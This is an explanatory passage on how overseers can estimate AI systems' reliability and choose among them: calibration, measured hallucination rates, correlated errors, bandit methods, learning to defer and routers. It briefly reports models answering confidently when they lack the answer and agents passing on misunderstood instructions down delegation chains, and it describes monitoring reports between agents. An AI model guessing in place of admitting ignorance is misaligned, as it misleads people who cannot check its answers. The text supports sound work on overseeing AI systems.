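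Models also differed in how they treated a teammate that failed after a good start. By the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of a teammate that had failed in games 4 and 5 than of one that had failed in games 1 and 2, which resembles the first-impression effect in people. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of the one that had failed later. Each pattern of failures had only ten runs, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic, so these differences may not carry over to other work.

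The agents remembered earlier games through a running summary. An overseer who has AI systems check each other's contracts could instead give them the counts, with or without fading, so that two missed clauses weigh the same whether or not the contracts were consecutive. Chen didn't test this, and an agent might still read too much into a streak if it can see the dates.

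## Can a system's stated confidence guide trust on a single task?

A track record gives one estimate for a whole domain. The estimate for B on contracts is about 86%, whether the contract is a two-page lease or a merger agreement with 40 schedules. If B also gives a confidence level with each answer, the overseer may be able to tell the easy contracts from the hard ones.

Suppose B states 98% confidence on 70 of 100 contracts and 58% on the other 30, and is right exactly that often in each group. Overall, it is still right on 86. At the earlier costs of 2 for a review and 50 for an undetected error, reviewing all 100 contracts costs 200. Reviewing only the 30 doubtful ones costs 60, and the expected 1.4 errors in the rest cost another 70, for a total of 130.

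A chatbot can state its confidence as a number next to its answer, and some models return a probability for each piece of text they produce. An overseer can also estimate confidence by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answer recurs. All of these numbers need testing before anyone relies on them.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It has good discrimination if it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

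A system's confidence can be well calibrated but fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 contracts right. The first states 80% confidence on every contract, so its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The second states 99% on the 80 it gets right and 97% on the 20 it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, but its confidence is far too high.

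With the first system, the overseer has to review every contract, at a cost of 200. With the second, an overseer who took the stated confidence at face value would review nothing, because both levels are above the 96% threshold, and would lose 1,000. One who had noticed the pattern would review only the contracts marked 97% and pay 40. Bad calibration is therefore the easier fault to manage. Past results can show how often a system is right when it states 97% confidence, but no adjustment to the first system's numbers will reveal which 20 contracts are wrong.

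Discrimination can also look better than it is when the overseer measures it across several domains at once. Suppose a system states 95% confidence on each of 100 translations and 60% on each of 100 contract reviews, and gets 95 of the translations and 60 of the reviews right. The AUROC for all 200 tasks is 0.75, but within each domain it is 0.5. The system's confidence shows only that it is better at translations than at contract reviews, which its track record already shows.

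### Measuring calibration with few checks

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The overseer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50% to 60% and 60% to 70%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|.

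If a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten at 60% and gets six right, the gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 20 points and zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 10 points.

On small samples the ECE is too high, because chance creates a gap between stated confidence and accuracy in every bin. The formula counts only the size of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated system whose answers fall equally into five bins, at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, the ECE will average 16 points after 20 checks and 10 points after 50. It takes about 5,000 checks to bring the average down to one point.

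Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real faults. Suppose a system is right on 85% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and on 75% of an equal number it gives with 65% confidence. A single bin shows no gap between confidence and accuracy, while two bins show gaps of 10 points each. With a few dozen checks, the overseer learns more by comparing the number of right answers with the number expected from the stated confidence. If a system states 90% confidence on each of twenty contracts, it should get about 18 right, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If it gets only 14 right, it is almost certainly overconfident.

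### Recalibrating the numbers

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the success rate that past results suggest. The simplest method, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, T. The overseer converts the confidence to odds, raises the odds to the power 1/T, and converts the result back:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T).

With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.36 to 1, or 81%. A confidence of 80% becomes 67%. To find T, the overseer tries many values on a set of answers already checked and keeps the one that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

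Temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a system that is right 70% of the time when it states 50% confidence. Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt proposed in 1999, adds a second number that multiplies all the odds. Multiplying them by 2.33 would turn 50% into 70%.

Isotonic regression assumes only one thing about the shape of the correction, which is that higher confidence never means a lower success rate. Suppose a system has given ten answers at each of four confidence levels.

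| Stated confidence | Right out of 10 | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 8 | 70% |
| 80% | 6 | 70% |
| 95% | 9 | 90% |

Answers given at 70% confidence succeeded more often than those given at 80%, which breaks the rule. The method therefore merges the two groups and assigns both their combined success rate, 14 out of 20.

More flexible calibration methods need more labelled answers. Suppose a system states 95% confidence in every answer but is right 81% of the time. The 95% interval around the temperature-scaled value runs from about 68% to 90% with 50 labelled answers, and from 75% to 86% with 200. Platt scaling needs somewhat more labelled answers than temperature scaling, and they need to cover a range of confidence levels. In Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 comparison, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression until the calibration set had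 somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases. Isotonic regression can also be overconfident on small samples. If the ten most confident answers were all right, it sets the top confidence level to 100%.

Testing whether a system states lower confidence when it is wrong requires a sample of wrong answers, and these are usually scarce. A hundred labelled answers from a system that is 97% reliable will include about three mistakes, which is too few. Collecting 20 mistakes would take nearly 700 answers.

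The overseer needs these curves before comparing systems. Suppose A states 90% confidence in its answer about a contract and B states 80%. If A's past results call for T = 2, its 90% corrects to 75%. If B has been underconfident and needs T = 0.75, its 80% corrects to 86%. The overseer should then prefer B's answer, even though A stated higher confidence.

### When one curve is wrong in every domain

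With three systems and three domains, fitting a separate curve for each system in each domain takes 900 checks at 100 labels per curve. Fitting one curve per system across all domains takes only 300, but the results can be badly wrong.

Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on each of 100 contracts, 100 coding tasks and 100 translations, and gets 60, 85 and 95 of them right. It is right on 240 of 300, so recalibrating on the pooled results lowers its 90% to 80%. This matches its overall accuracy but is 20 points too high for contracts, 5 too low for code and 15 too low for translation. Even the overall match depends on the task mix. If contracts rise to 80% of the tasks where it reports 90%, and code and translation split the rest evenly, the system will be right on only 66% of them.

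Partial pooling works here as it does for track records. Each system has one curve, which each domain can shift up or down. If the pooled 80% counts as ten imagined results, eight of them right, then getting 60 of 100 contracts right gives a corrected confidence of 62%. Getting three of only five right would give 73%.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter standard. It requires the confidence to match the success rate at every confidence level within every group on a list. The groups can overlap, so a long contract in Spanish might belong to the groups for contracts, long documents and Spanish texts. The procedure starts with a fit to the pooled data and looks for a group and a confidence level where the confidence and the success rate differ by more than a set tolerance. It adjusts the confidence of those answers to match their success rate,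 then searches again, because the adjustment may have created a mismatch in an overlapping group. It stops when no mismatch exceeds the tolerance.

Overlapping groups need fewer labels, because the Spanish contract counts towards all three. But six groups at five confidence levels make 30 cells, and testing each at the usual 5% standard would raise one or two false alarms even if every cell were fine. A small firm can reasonably require calibration only in groups with a few dozen results. Problems can also go unnoticed in groups that aren't on the list. If merger agreements aren't a separate group, the system can still be overconfident about them while looking perfectly calibrated on contracts as a whole.

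### Answering when it doesn't know

A system's crudest signal of confidence is whether it answers a question or declines. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and has since updated the test.

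Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the correct answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was only 4% at high effort.

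The 59% figure is not the share of Astra's answers that are wrong. The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and any two of the three figures give the third. The table makes this calculation for four models, using the October figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for all but Fable 5.2. The last column leaves out refusals and partial answers.

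| Model and effort setting | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong | Right, when it gave a right or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 87% |

Astra was the second most accurate system, after Fable, so it answered between 12% and 21% of the questions wrong. When Fable doesn't know an answer, it guesses nearly as readily as Astra, but this happens less often.

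The better model depends on whether the overseer can check its answers. Opus answers more questions correctly than Argon, but about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with one in 25 of Argon's. An overseer who will check every answer anyway gets more help from Opus. One who can't check is better off with Argon, although it will leave half the questions unanswered. A low guessing rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

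The rate also changes with the version and the settings. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for GPT-6 Astra, nine points below its successor. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was at high effort, and the firm lists 4% at medium effort. A recalibration curve therefore applies only to one version at one setting. For legal questions, the firm's separate results for law are more relevant. The test also covers only factual recall, and a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still give a confident misreading of a contract.

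### When two systems agree

An overseer can also gauge confidence by giving the same contract to two systems and checking whether they agree. Suppose the question is whether the contract contains a certain clause, and A and B are each right 86% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 74% of contracts and both are wrong on 2%, so when they agree, they are right 97% of the time. That is above the 96% threshold, so the overseer could skip the review.

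Errors are rarely independent, though. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two systems with error rates e₁ and e₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The table applies it to A and B. The last column gives the share of A's errors that B would expose by disagreeing.

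| Error correlation | Both wrong | Right when they agree | A's errors that B exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 97% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 94% | 65% |
| 0.47 | 8% | 91% | 46% |
| 0.68 | 10% | 89% | 28% |
| 1 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Real systems fall in the middle rows. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models with public weights to judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' mistakes on the false statements. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured correlations of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models in the same family, and 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model. At any of these values, agreement between A and B no longer justifies skipping the review, because an overseer who reviewed only the contracts on which A and B disagreed would miss between a third and nearly three-quarters of A's errors.

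Agreement between two systems is least informative on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. With more options, two mistaken systems could give different answers, which would reveal an error, but they often choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. If A and B's errors have a correlation of 0.47 and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, an answer they share would be right about 95% of the time. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, it would be right 99% of the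 time.

More accurate models share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the first leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Sharing a developer added only two points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer tests support the main point. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

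Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities, and their errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65. If every pair of models has this correlation, the average of all 15 estimates is about as informative as 1.5 independent estimates.

Results are more favourable when one system is much less varied than the alternatives. *LLMs as a Jury* found that, on a 2024 mathematics competition, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than panels made by asking one model repeatedly. But with equally strong frontier models on two other tests, the mixed panels' advantage was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

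It might seem best to choose a second system from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer gains more by choosing a second system that is accurate in the domain. (A different developer is still a sensible choice for an AI judge, which may also favour wording like its own.)

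They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The overseer asks both systems about each claim and its opposite in separate questions. If both systems accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, both have made a mistake. For a contract, the pair could be "the tenant may sublet" and "the tenant may not sublet". Depending on the data, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. It can't catch the rest, where both systems accept the false claim and reject the true one.

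### Five confident mistakes

People also have to learn how far to rely on a system's stated confidence, and a few bad examples can affect them for a long time. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

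In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a good guide. Another group saw ten questions of this kind, then five on which the AI was wrong with a confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more like the first ten. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. Five answers that were right but had low confidence also lowered the bets, though by less. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats the two kinds of mismatch alike, but Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that a measure designed for users should treat them differently.

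The researchers call the normal answers calibrated, but by the usual definition they weren't. Right answers had a confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so an answer at 60% was always right, not right 60% of the time. The AI's confidence was excellent at separating right answers from wrong ones, and participants could do well by accepting anything above about 50%, though that rule failed on the five confident mistakes.

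Some of the lasting caution was reasonable. By the end, a typical participant in this group had seen about 14 right answers and five wrong ones at a confidence of 70% or more. Someone who counted them all equally would put the success rate at 74%, compared with the 100% that the control group saw. To go back to betting as before, participants had to realise that the bad spell was over, and they were not told that it was.

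A single confident mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three, five, seven and nine each lowered them. Bets fell most after five confident mistakes, but earnings over the later questions kept falling, from 207 cents with none to 158 after five and 118 after nine.

Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When the confident mistakes were all in trivia or all in mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the drop carried over, compared with about a third in Biswas and colleagues' experiment with three tasks. Some carryover made sense because participants were using the same AI for both types. It still cost them money, because the AI's confidence remained just as good a guide on the type without the confident mistakes.

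### Reactions to an AI that declines

A system that declines doubtful questions would make fewer confident mistakes, but people may not like being left without an answer. In Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues' (2026) *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. They chose first, then saw its advice and could change their answer. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle. The researchers measured acceptance of advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

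The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among the 115 who thought most highly of their own skill, 38.2% accepted the final advice if the AI had always advised, compared with 53.3% if it had sometimes declined. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy on the tasks didn't predict who would respond well when the AI declined to advise.

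The self-described experts who always got advice accepted less of it as the experiment went on, although all of it was sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of acceptance, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained. Another factor may be that people in the always-advised group were sometimes advised to switch from one good option to another. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements drove the decline, though with so few experts they could have missed a modest effect.

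The AI in this experiment declined at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. Its silences therefore did not indicate which decisions were hard, and participants never learned who had been right. The experiment shows how people react to silence itself. No one has yet tested whether people would learn to check their own work more carefully when a system like Gemini 4 Argon declines.

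## Which system should get the next task?

Once an overseer has an estimate of each system's reliability, and perhaps a recalibrated confidence for the task at hand, they can compare the options by expected cost:

fee + cost of delay + (chance of an uncaught error × cost of that error).

The overseer should pick the option with the lowest total. A person who could do the work is one of the options, and a system with a reviewer is a separate option from the same system without one.

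### The cheapest option for one contract

Suppose B charges 0.5 per contract and its estimated reliability is still 86%. A reviewer who costs 2 catches 70% of B's errors. A lawyer who does the whole job charges 10 and gets 2% of contracts wrong, and the extra time costs the client another 1.

| Option | Error costs 5 | Error costs 50 | Error costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, unread | 1.2 | 7.3 | 68.7 |
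| B, with a review | 2.7 | 4.5 | 23.0 |
| Lawyer | 11.1 | 12.0 | 21.0 |

If an error costs less than about 21 units, sending out B's work unread is cheapest. Between about 21 and 407 units, the overseer should pay for a review, and above that they should give the contract to the lawyer. B's lead over A is so small that a difference in fees can easily reverse it. When an error costs 50 units and nobody reviews the work, A would be cheaper overall if it charged a third of a unit less than B.

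Response time can distinguish systems that are otherwise similar. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimated response times of 262 and 32 seconds for two models with similar accuracy and cost on a test of conversational agents.

The same rule works for a system whose aims differ from the overseer's, as long as the overseer judges outcomes by their own aims. In an example from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob can first learn one value that isn't in the box, but his own payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her. Letting Bob decide would earn Alice an average of 1.92 over the 12 equally likely situations. That is slightly less than 2, so she should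 keep the decision, but Bob's extra knowledge nearly makes up for his different aims.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that handing an agent every kind of decision makes sense only if its aims and beliefs match the overseer's almost perfectly. Handing over one kind of task can make sense with a much poorer match, which is another reason to decide domain by domain.

### Why the favourite shouldn't get every task

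The rule for a single task does not account for what the overseer could learn from that task. An overseer who applies the rule to each task in turn will always pick the system with the best current estimate, a policy known as greedy choice.

With equal fees, greedy choice gives the next contract to B, because B's estimated reliability is 86.4% and A's is 85.7%. A gets no contracts while B's estimate stays higher. If B is really 90% reliable, there is about a one-in-three chance that A will never get another contract, even if A is nearly flawless.

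Even if A gets a turn, it may soon lose it. Suppose B fails the next contract, which lowers its estimated reliability to 83% and puts A ahead. If A then fails too, its estimate drops to 75% and B gets the work back. If B is actually 90% reliable, its estimate has only about a 2% chance of ever falling to 75%, so A will probably never get another turn after that one mistake.

The overseer would lose very little by trying A, and because A's record is so short, one more result could change the overseer's choice. Suppose the overseer checks this contract and then sticks with whichever system has the higher estimated success rate. The expected success rate on later contracts is 87.3% if A gets this one and 86.8% if B does. Giving it to A therefore raises the expected total number of successes if at least two more contracts follow.

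### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In 1933, William Thompson proposed a solution for choosing between medical treatments. To apply his method to AI systems, a program draws one random reliability for each system from its Beta distribution before each task, then gives the task to the system with the highest draw. After the result is checked, the program updates that system's distribution.

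Each system's chance of getting a task then equals its chance of being the best. For the next contract, that is about 54% for A, 45% for B and less than 1% for C. A has a 55% chance of being better than B, but there is a small chance that C is better than both. Suppose the draws are 0.91 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.47 for C, so A gets the contract. If A succeeds, its chance of getting the following contract rises to about 59%. If it fails, the chance drops to about 25%, so A still has a good chance of another test. When fees differ, the program can convert each draw into an expected cost and pick the system with the lowest.

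An upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, explores without using random draws. It adds a bonus to each system's success rate, and the bonus is larger for systems with fewer results. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, use the version

score = success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of results and n is the number for that system. With 28 contract results in total, the scores are as follows.

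| System | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| B, 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| C, 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.39 |

A gets the next contract. C ranks above B because C has only three results, which leaves its accuracy very uncertain. Even if A got its next 14 contracts right, the rule would send the following one to C, because C's bonus grows with ln t. The overseer can make such tests rarer by multiplying the bonus by a number below 1, but the rule then behaves more like greedy choice.

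The two methods also differ when results arrive late. If ten contracts come in before anyone has checked the first, a UCB rule that uses only checked results will give all ten to A, while Thompson sampling will probably split them between A and B. If systems change over time, giving results less weight as they age keeps the distributions wide enough for Thompson sampling to continue testing.

The long-run benefit of exploring can be large. Choi and colleagues measure it by regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. They construct a case in which greedy choice's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so 100 times as many tasks bring roughly 100 times the regret. The upper limit on regret for their own exploring method grows with the square root of the number of tasks, multiplied by the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000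 raises that limit only about 20-fold.

### Using what the overseer knows about the task

A contextual bandit method takes the features of each task into account, such as a contract's type, length or language. LinUCB, a common method of this kind, estimates a system's success on a task as a weighted sum of the task's features. Its score is

θ·x + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x),

where x is the list of features, θ holds the weights learned from past results, and α sets the size of the bonus. M is a matrix that summarises the features of the tasks the system has already done. The bonus is therefore large when the new task differs from those earlier ones.

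Take the earlier split of B's contracts, with 15 leases, all correct, and five merger agreements, three of them correct. Suppose A's five contracts were all leases. If the only feature is the type of contract, and α and the starting entries of M are 1, each score simplifies to

successes / (n + 1) + 1/√(n + 1),

with n counting only contracts of that type. On a lease, A scores 1.24 and B 1.19. On a merger agreement, A scores 1.00 and B 0.91. A would get either contract, but it would get the merger agreement only because nobody has seen it review one.

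Choi and colleagues used LinUCB to help AI agents choose whom to consult. In one test, GPT-5 and three much smaller models answered hard science questions, each consulting one peer per round. LinUCB's features included each peer's past performance and how much its answer differed from the agent's own. After learning on half the questions, the agents averaged 58% on the other half, compared with 46% when they chose peers themselves and 44% when they chose at random. With four stronger models, LinUCB and the agents' own choices led to similar regret, as we would expect when the choice of peer matters less.

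### Do AI delegators test their peers enough?

An overseer may let an AI system assign tasks to other systems. To test how well such a system explores, Choi and colleagues had a language model assign 50 arithmetic questions to two simulated peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

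Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds and give it nearly all the questions. In many runs, they chose the weaker peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two in several versions of the test, but much less than the UCB rule did.

Ending up with the weaker peer doesn't prove bad reasoning here, because distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 384 checks of each system, by the earlier formula for comparing two systems. Committing after a handful of results is harder to defend. It was also a mistake in a more extreme version, where Qwen often gave nearly all its questions to a peer that was right 10% of the time when the alternative was right 50% of the time.

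When Qwen had to choose between a peer that was right 60% of the time and one that was right 40% of the time, it chose the weaker one for most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when an outside program calculated the scores and Qwen only had to read them. The models in these tests are old by now, so newer ones may explore better, but an overseer can avoid relying on that by having ordinary software do the calculation.

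### When a trial could do serious harm

Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation as a bandit problem. In each round, the overseer decides whether to delegate, sees how well it went, and uses the results so far to make the next decision. In preliminary simulations with a UCB rule, the choices converged on the best policy. But they warn that learning by trial becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, and recommend their expected-value calculation for one-off or high-impact decisions.

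The contract example shows why. If an uncaught error cost 5,000, giving A a contract would cost about 217 on average, even with the review that catches 70% of errors. The lawyer would cost 111. Each trial of A would therefore cost about 106 more than using the lawyer, and one uncaught error could cost far more than everything the overseer hoped to save.

The overseer can instead test A on old contracts whose correct reviews are already known. Each test requires paying A's fee and taking the time to compare two reviews, but a mistake harms nobody. If A got 20 of these right, the estimate for A would rise from 86% to 96%. A can also review live contracts alongside the lawyer, while only the lawyer's review goes to the client. This avoids the risk that old contracts are easier than current ones or that A saw them in training.

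Like any short record without failures, both kinds of trial provide little evidence about rare disasters. An overseer who fears a ruinous mistake has to limit what A can do or keep a person in charge of the decision.

### Learning to defer to several experts

The methods above need the overseer to choose the domains or features in advance. Learning to defer instead trains a model on individual cases to decide whether to answer itself or pass the case to an expert, which may be a person or another AI system. The loss is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The best rule is therefore to defer to the most accurate expert for that case whenever that expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

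Suppose the model sorts contract clauses into five types and gives its answer a 70% chance of being right. If one lawyer gets 80% of such clauses right and another gets 65%, the model should pass the clause to the first. To do this, it has to learn both how to classify clauses and which clauses each lawyer tends to get right.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can lower accuracy in practice, even though it should never make the best possible result worse, since the model can ignore them. They trained an image classifier and gradually added simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% on other breeds, and guessed at random on everything else. As the number of experts grew, both the classifier and the whole system became less accurate.

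The cause is the way the model learns. For each training case, the standard method raises the score of the right answer and the score of every expert who got it right. This is like training on a larger set of options in which each answer has the weight

its true probability / (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies).

Suppose the right clause type has a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%. With no experts, they are 50 percentage points apart. Adding three experts who are each right 85% of the time reduces the weights to 20% and 6%, a gap of 14 points. With ten such experts, the weights are 7% and 2%, a gap of 5 points. The right type still comes first, but the smaller gap makes it harder for a model with limited data to tell the two apart.

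Liu and colleagues' method, PiCCE, raises the score of only one expert per case, the one the model currently scores highest among those who got the case right. The experts then add at most 1 to the denominator, however many there are, so the two clause types keep weights of at least 35% and 10%. Picking the highest-scoring expert from the whole group would also limit the total, but the loss would jump whenever the highest-scoring expert changed from one who was right to one who was wrong, which makes training difficult. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE can still learn the best rule, and report better performance with simulated and real experts.

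### Training with few labels or paid queries

Standard training also requires an answer from every expert on every case, which few overseers could collect. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to train with far fewer answers. Their model uses a few of an expert's past answers to predict which other cases the expert would get right, and these predictions then serve as training data. They tested the method on three image datasets, with as few as 20 labelled examples per expert on one of them. As the number of examples grew, the resulting system quickly approached the performance of one trained on the experts' real answers.

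The simulated experts had unusually clear strengths, though. On the two datasets with ten classes, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. That pattern is much easier to detect from a few examples than a lawyer's slight weakness on merger agreements would be.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a rule for choosing among experts while paying for fewer expert answers. The method starts with many candidate rules and a set of cases whose correct answers are known. For each case, it picks one expert at random and is more likely to query that expert when the remaining rules disagree about them. It then gives more weight to results it was unlikely to collect, to correct for querying selectively. An overseer who checks work selectively can make the same correction. The method matched the accuracy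 of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries.

With three AI systems and 300 old contracts, the overseer would need at most 300 reviews instead of 900. That saves a lot if the systems are expensive to run, but someone still has to know the right answer for all 300 contracts.

### Routers that choose among language models

A language-model router reads a request and picks the model that should answer it. Many early routers chose between a small, cheap model and a larger one. RouteLLM, from 2024, learned to do this from data on which answers people preferred. More recent routers choose among more models, and Li and colleagues compared ten such routers using 21 datasets and 33 models.

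One part of the comparison used 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies.

| How the model was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Ideal router | 91.6% |

The ideal router picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. The best real router gained only four points over the best single model, and choosing one model per dataset did slightly better than that router. Both the single model and the per-dataset models were chosen after the results were known. Even so, the comparison suggests that an overseer who picks the best system in each row of the table can get most of what current routers offer.

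The 20-point gap to the ideal router overstates what a better router could gain, because the ideal router also benefits from lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for some of this luck by having nine models answer each question ten times and using each model's majority answer. The ideal router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Using the majority answer removes luck that varies between attempts, but a model that keeps making the same lucky guess would still count as right.

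Li and colleagues also tested routers on 13 larger models with very different prices. The most accurate router was up to 4% more accurate than always using GPT-5, the best single model, and the largest cost saving at equal or better accuracy was 31.7%. Several routers did worse than GPT-5, and the commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from its own, larger set of models. The overseer should therefore compare any router with the best single system before paying for it.

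Lu and colleagues found that the choice of router matters little. Across five benchmarks, the top five of 21 methods were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average, and the best results were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ideal router. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was among the top two on every benchmark. Two good routers could pick different models on up to 70% of questions and still have nearly the same accuracy, because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between them.

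Routers mostly learn which models are good overall, but have trouble predicting which will succeed on a particular hard question. Increasing the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, and using a larger, fine-tuned model to process them, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers the start of each model's answer, since an attempt may reveal problems that aren't apparent from the question. For an overseer with a few dozen checked contracts, trying to predict the best system for each contract is unlikely to be worth the effort.

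### Keeping delegated work accountable

An AI system that receives a task may pass part of it to another. If B reviews a contract and sends the tax clauses to C, the overseer may not know that C was involved. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain, each agent may pass on any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can spread. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person.

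They also propose that each agent monitor those it delegates to and send a signed report up the chain. B would report on C's work, and the overseer would check how well B monitors C instead of checking C directly. This makes mistakes easier to trace, but it relies on B being a good checker, which is a separate skill from reviewing contracts.

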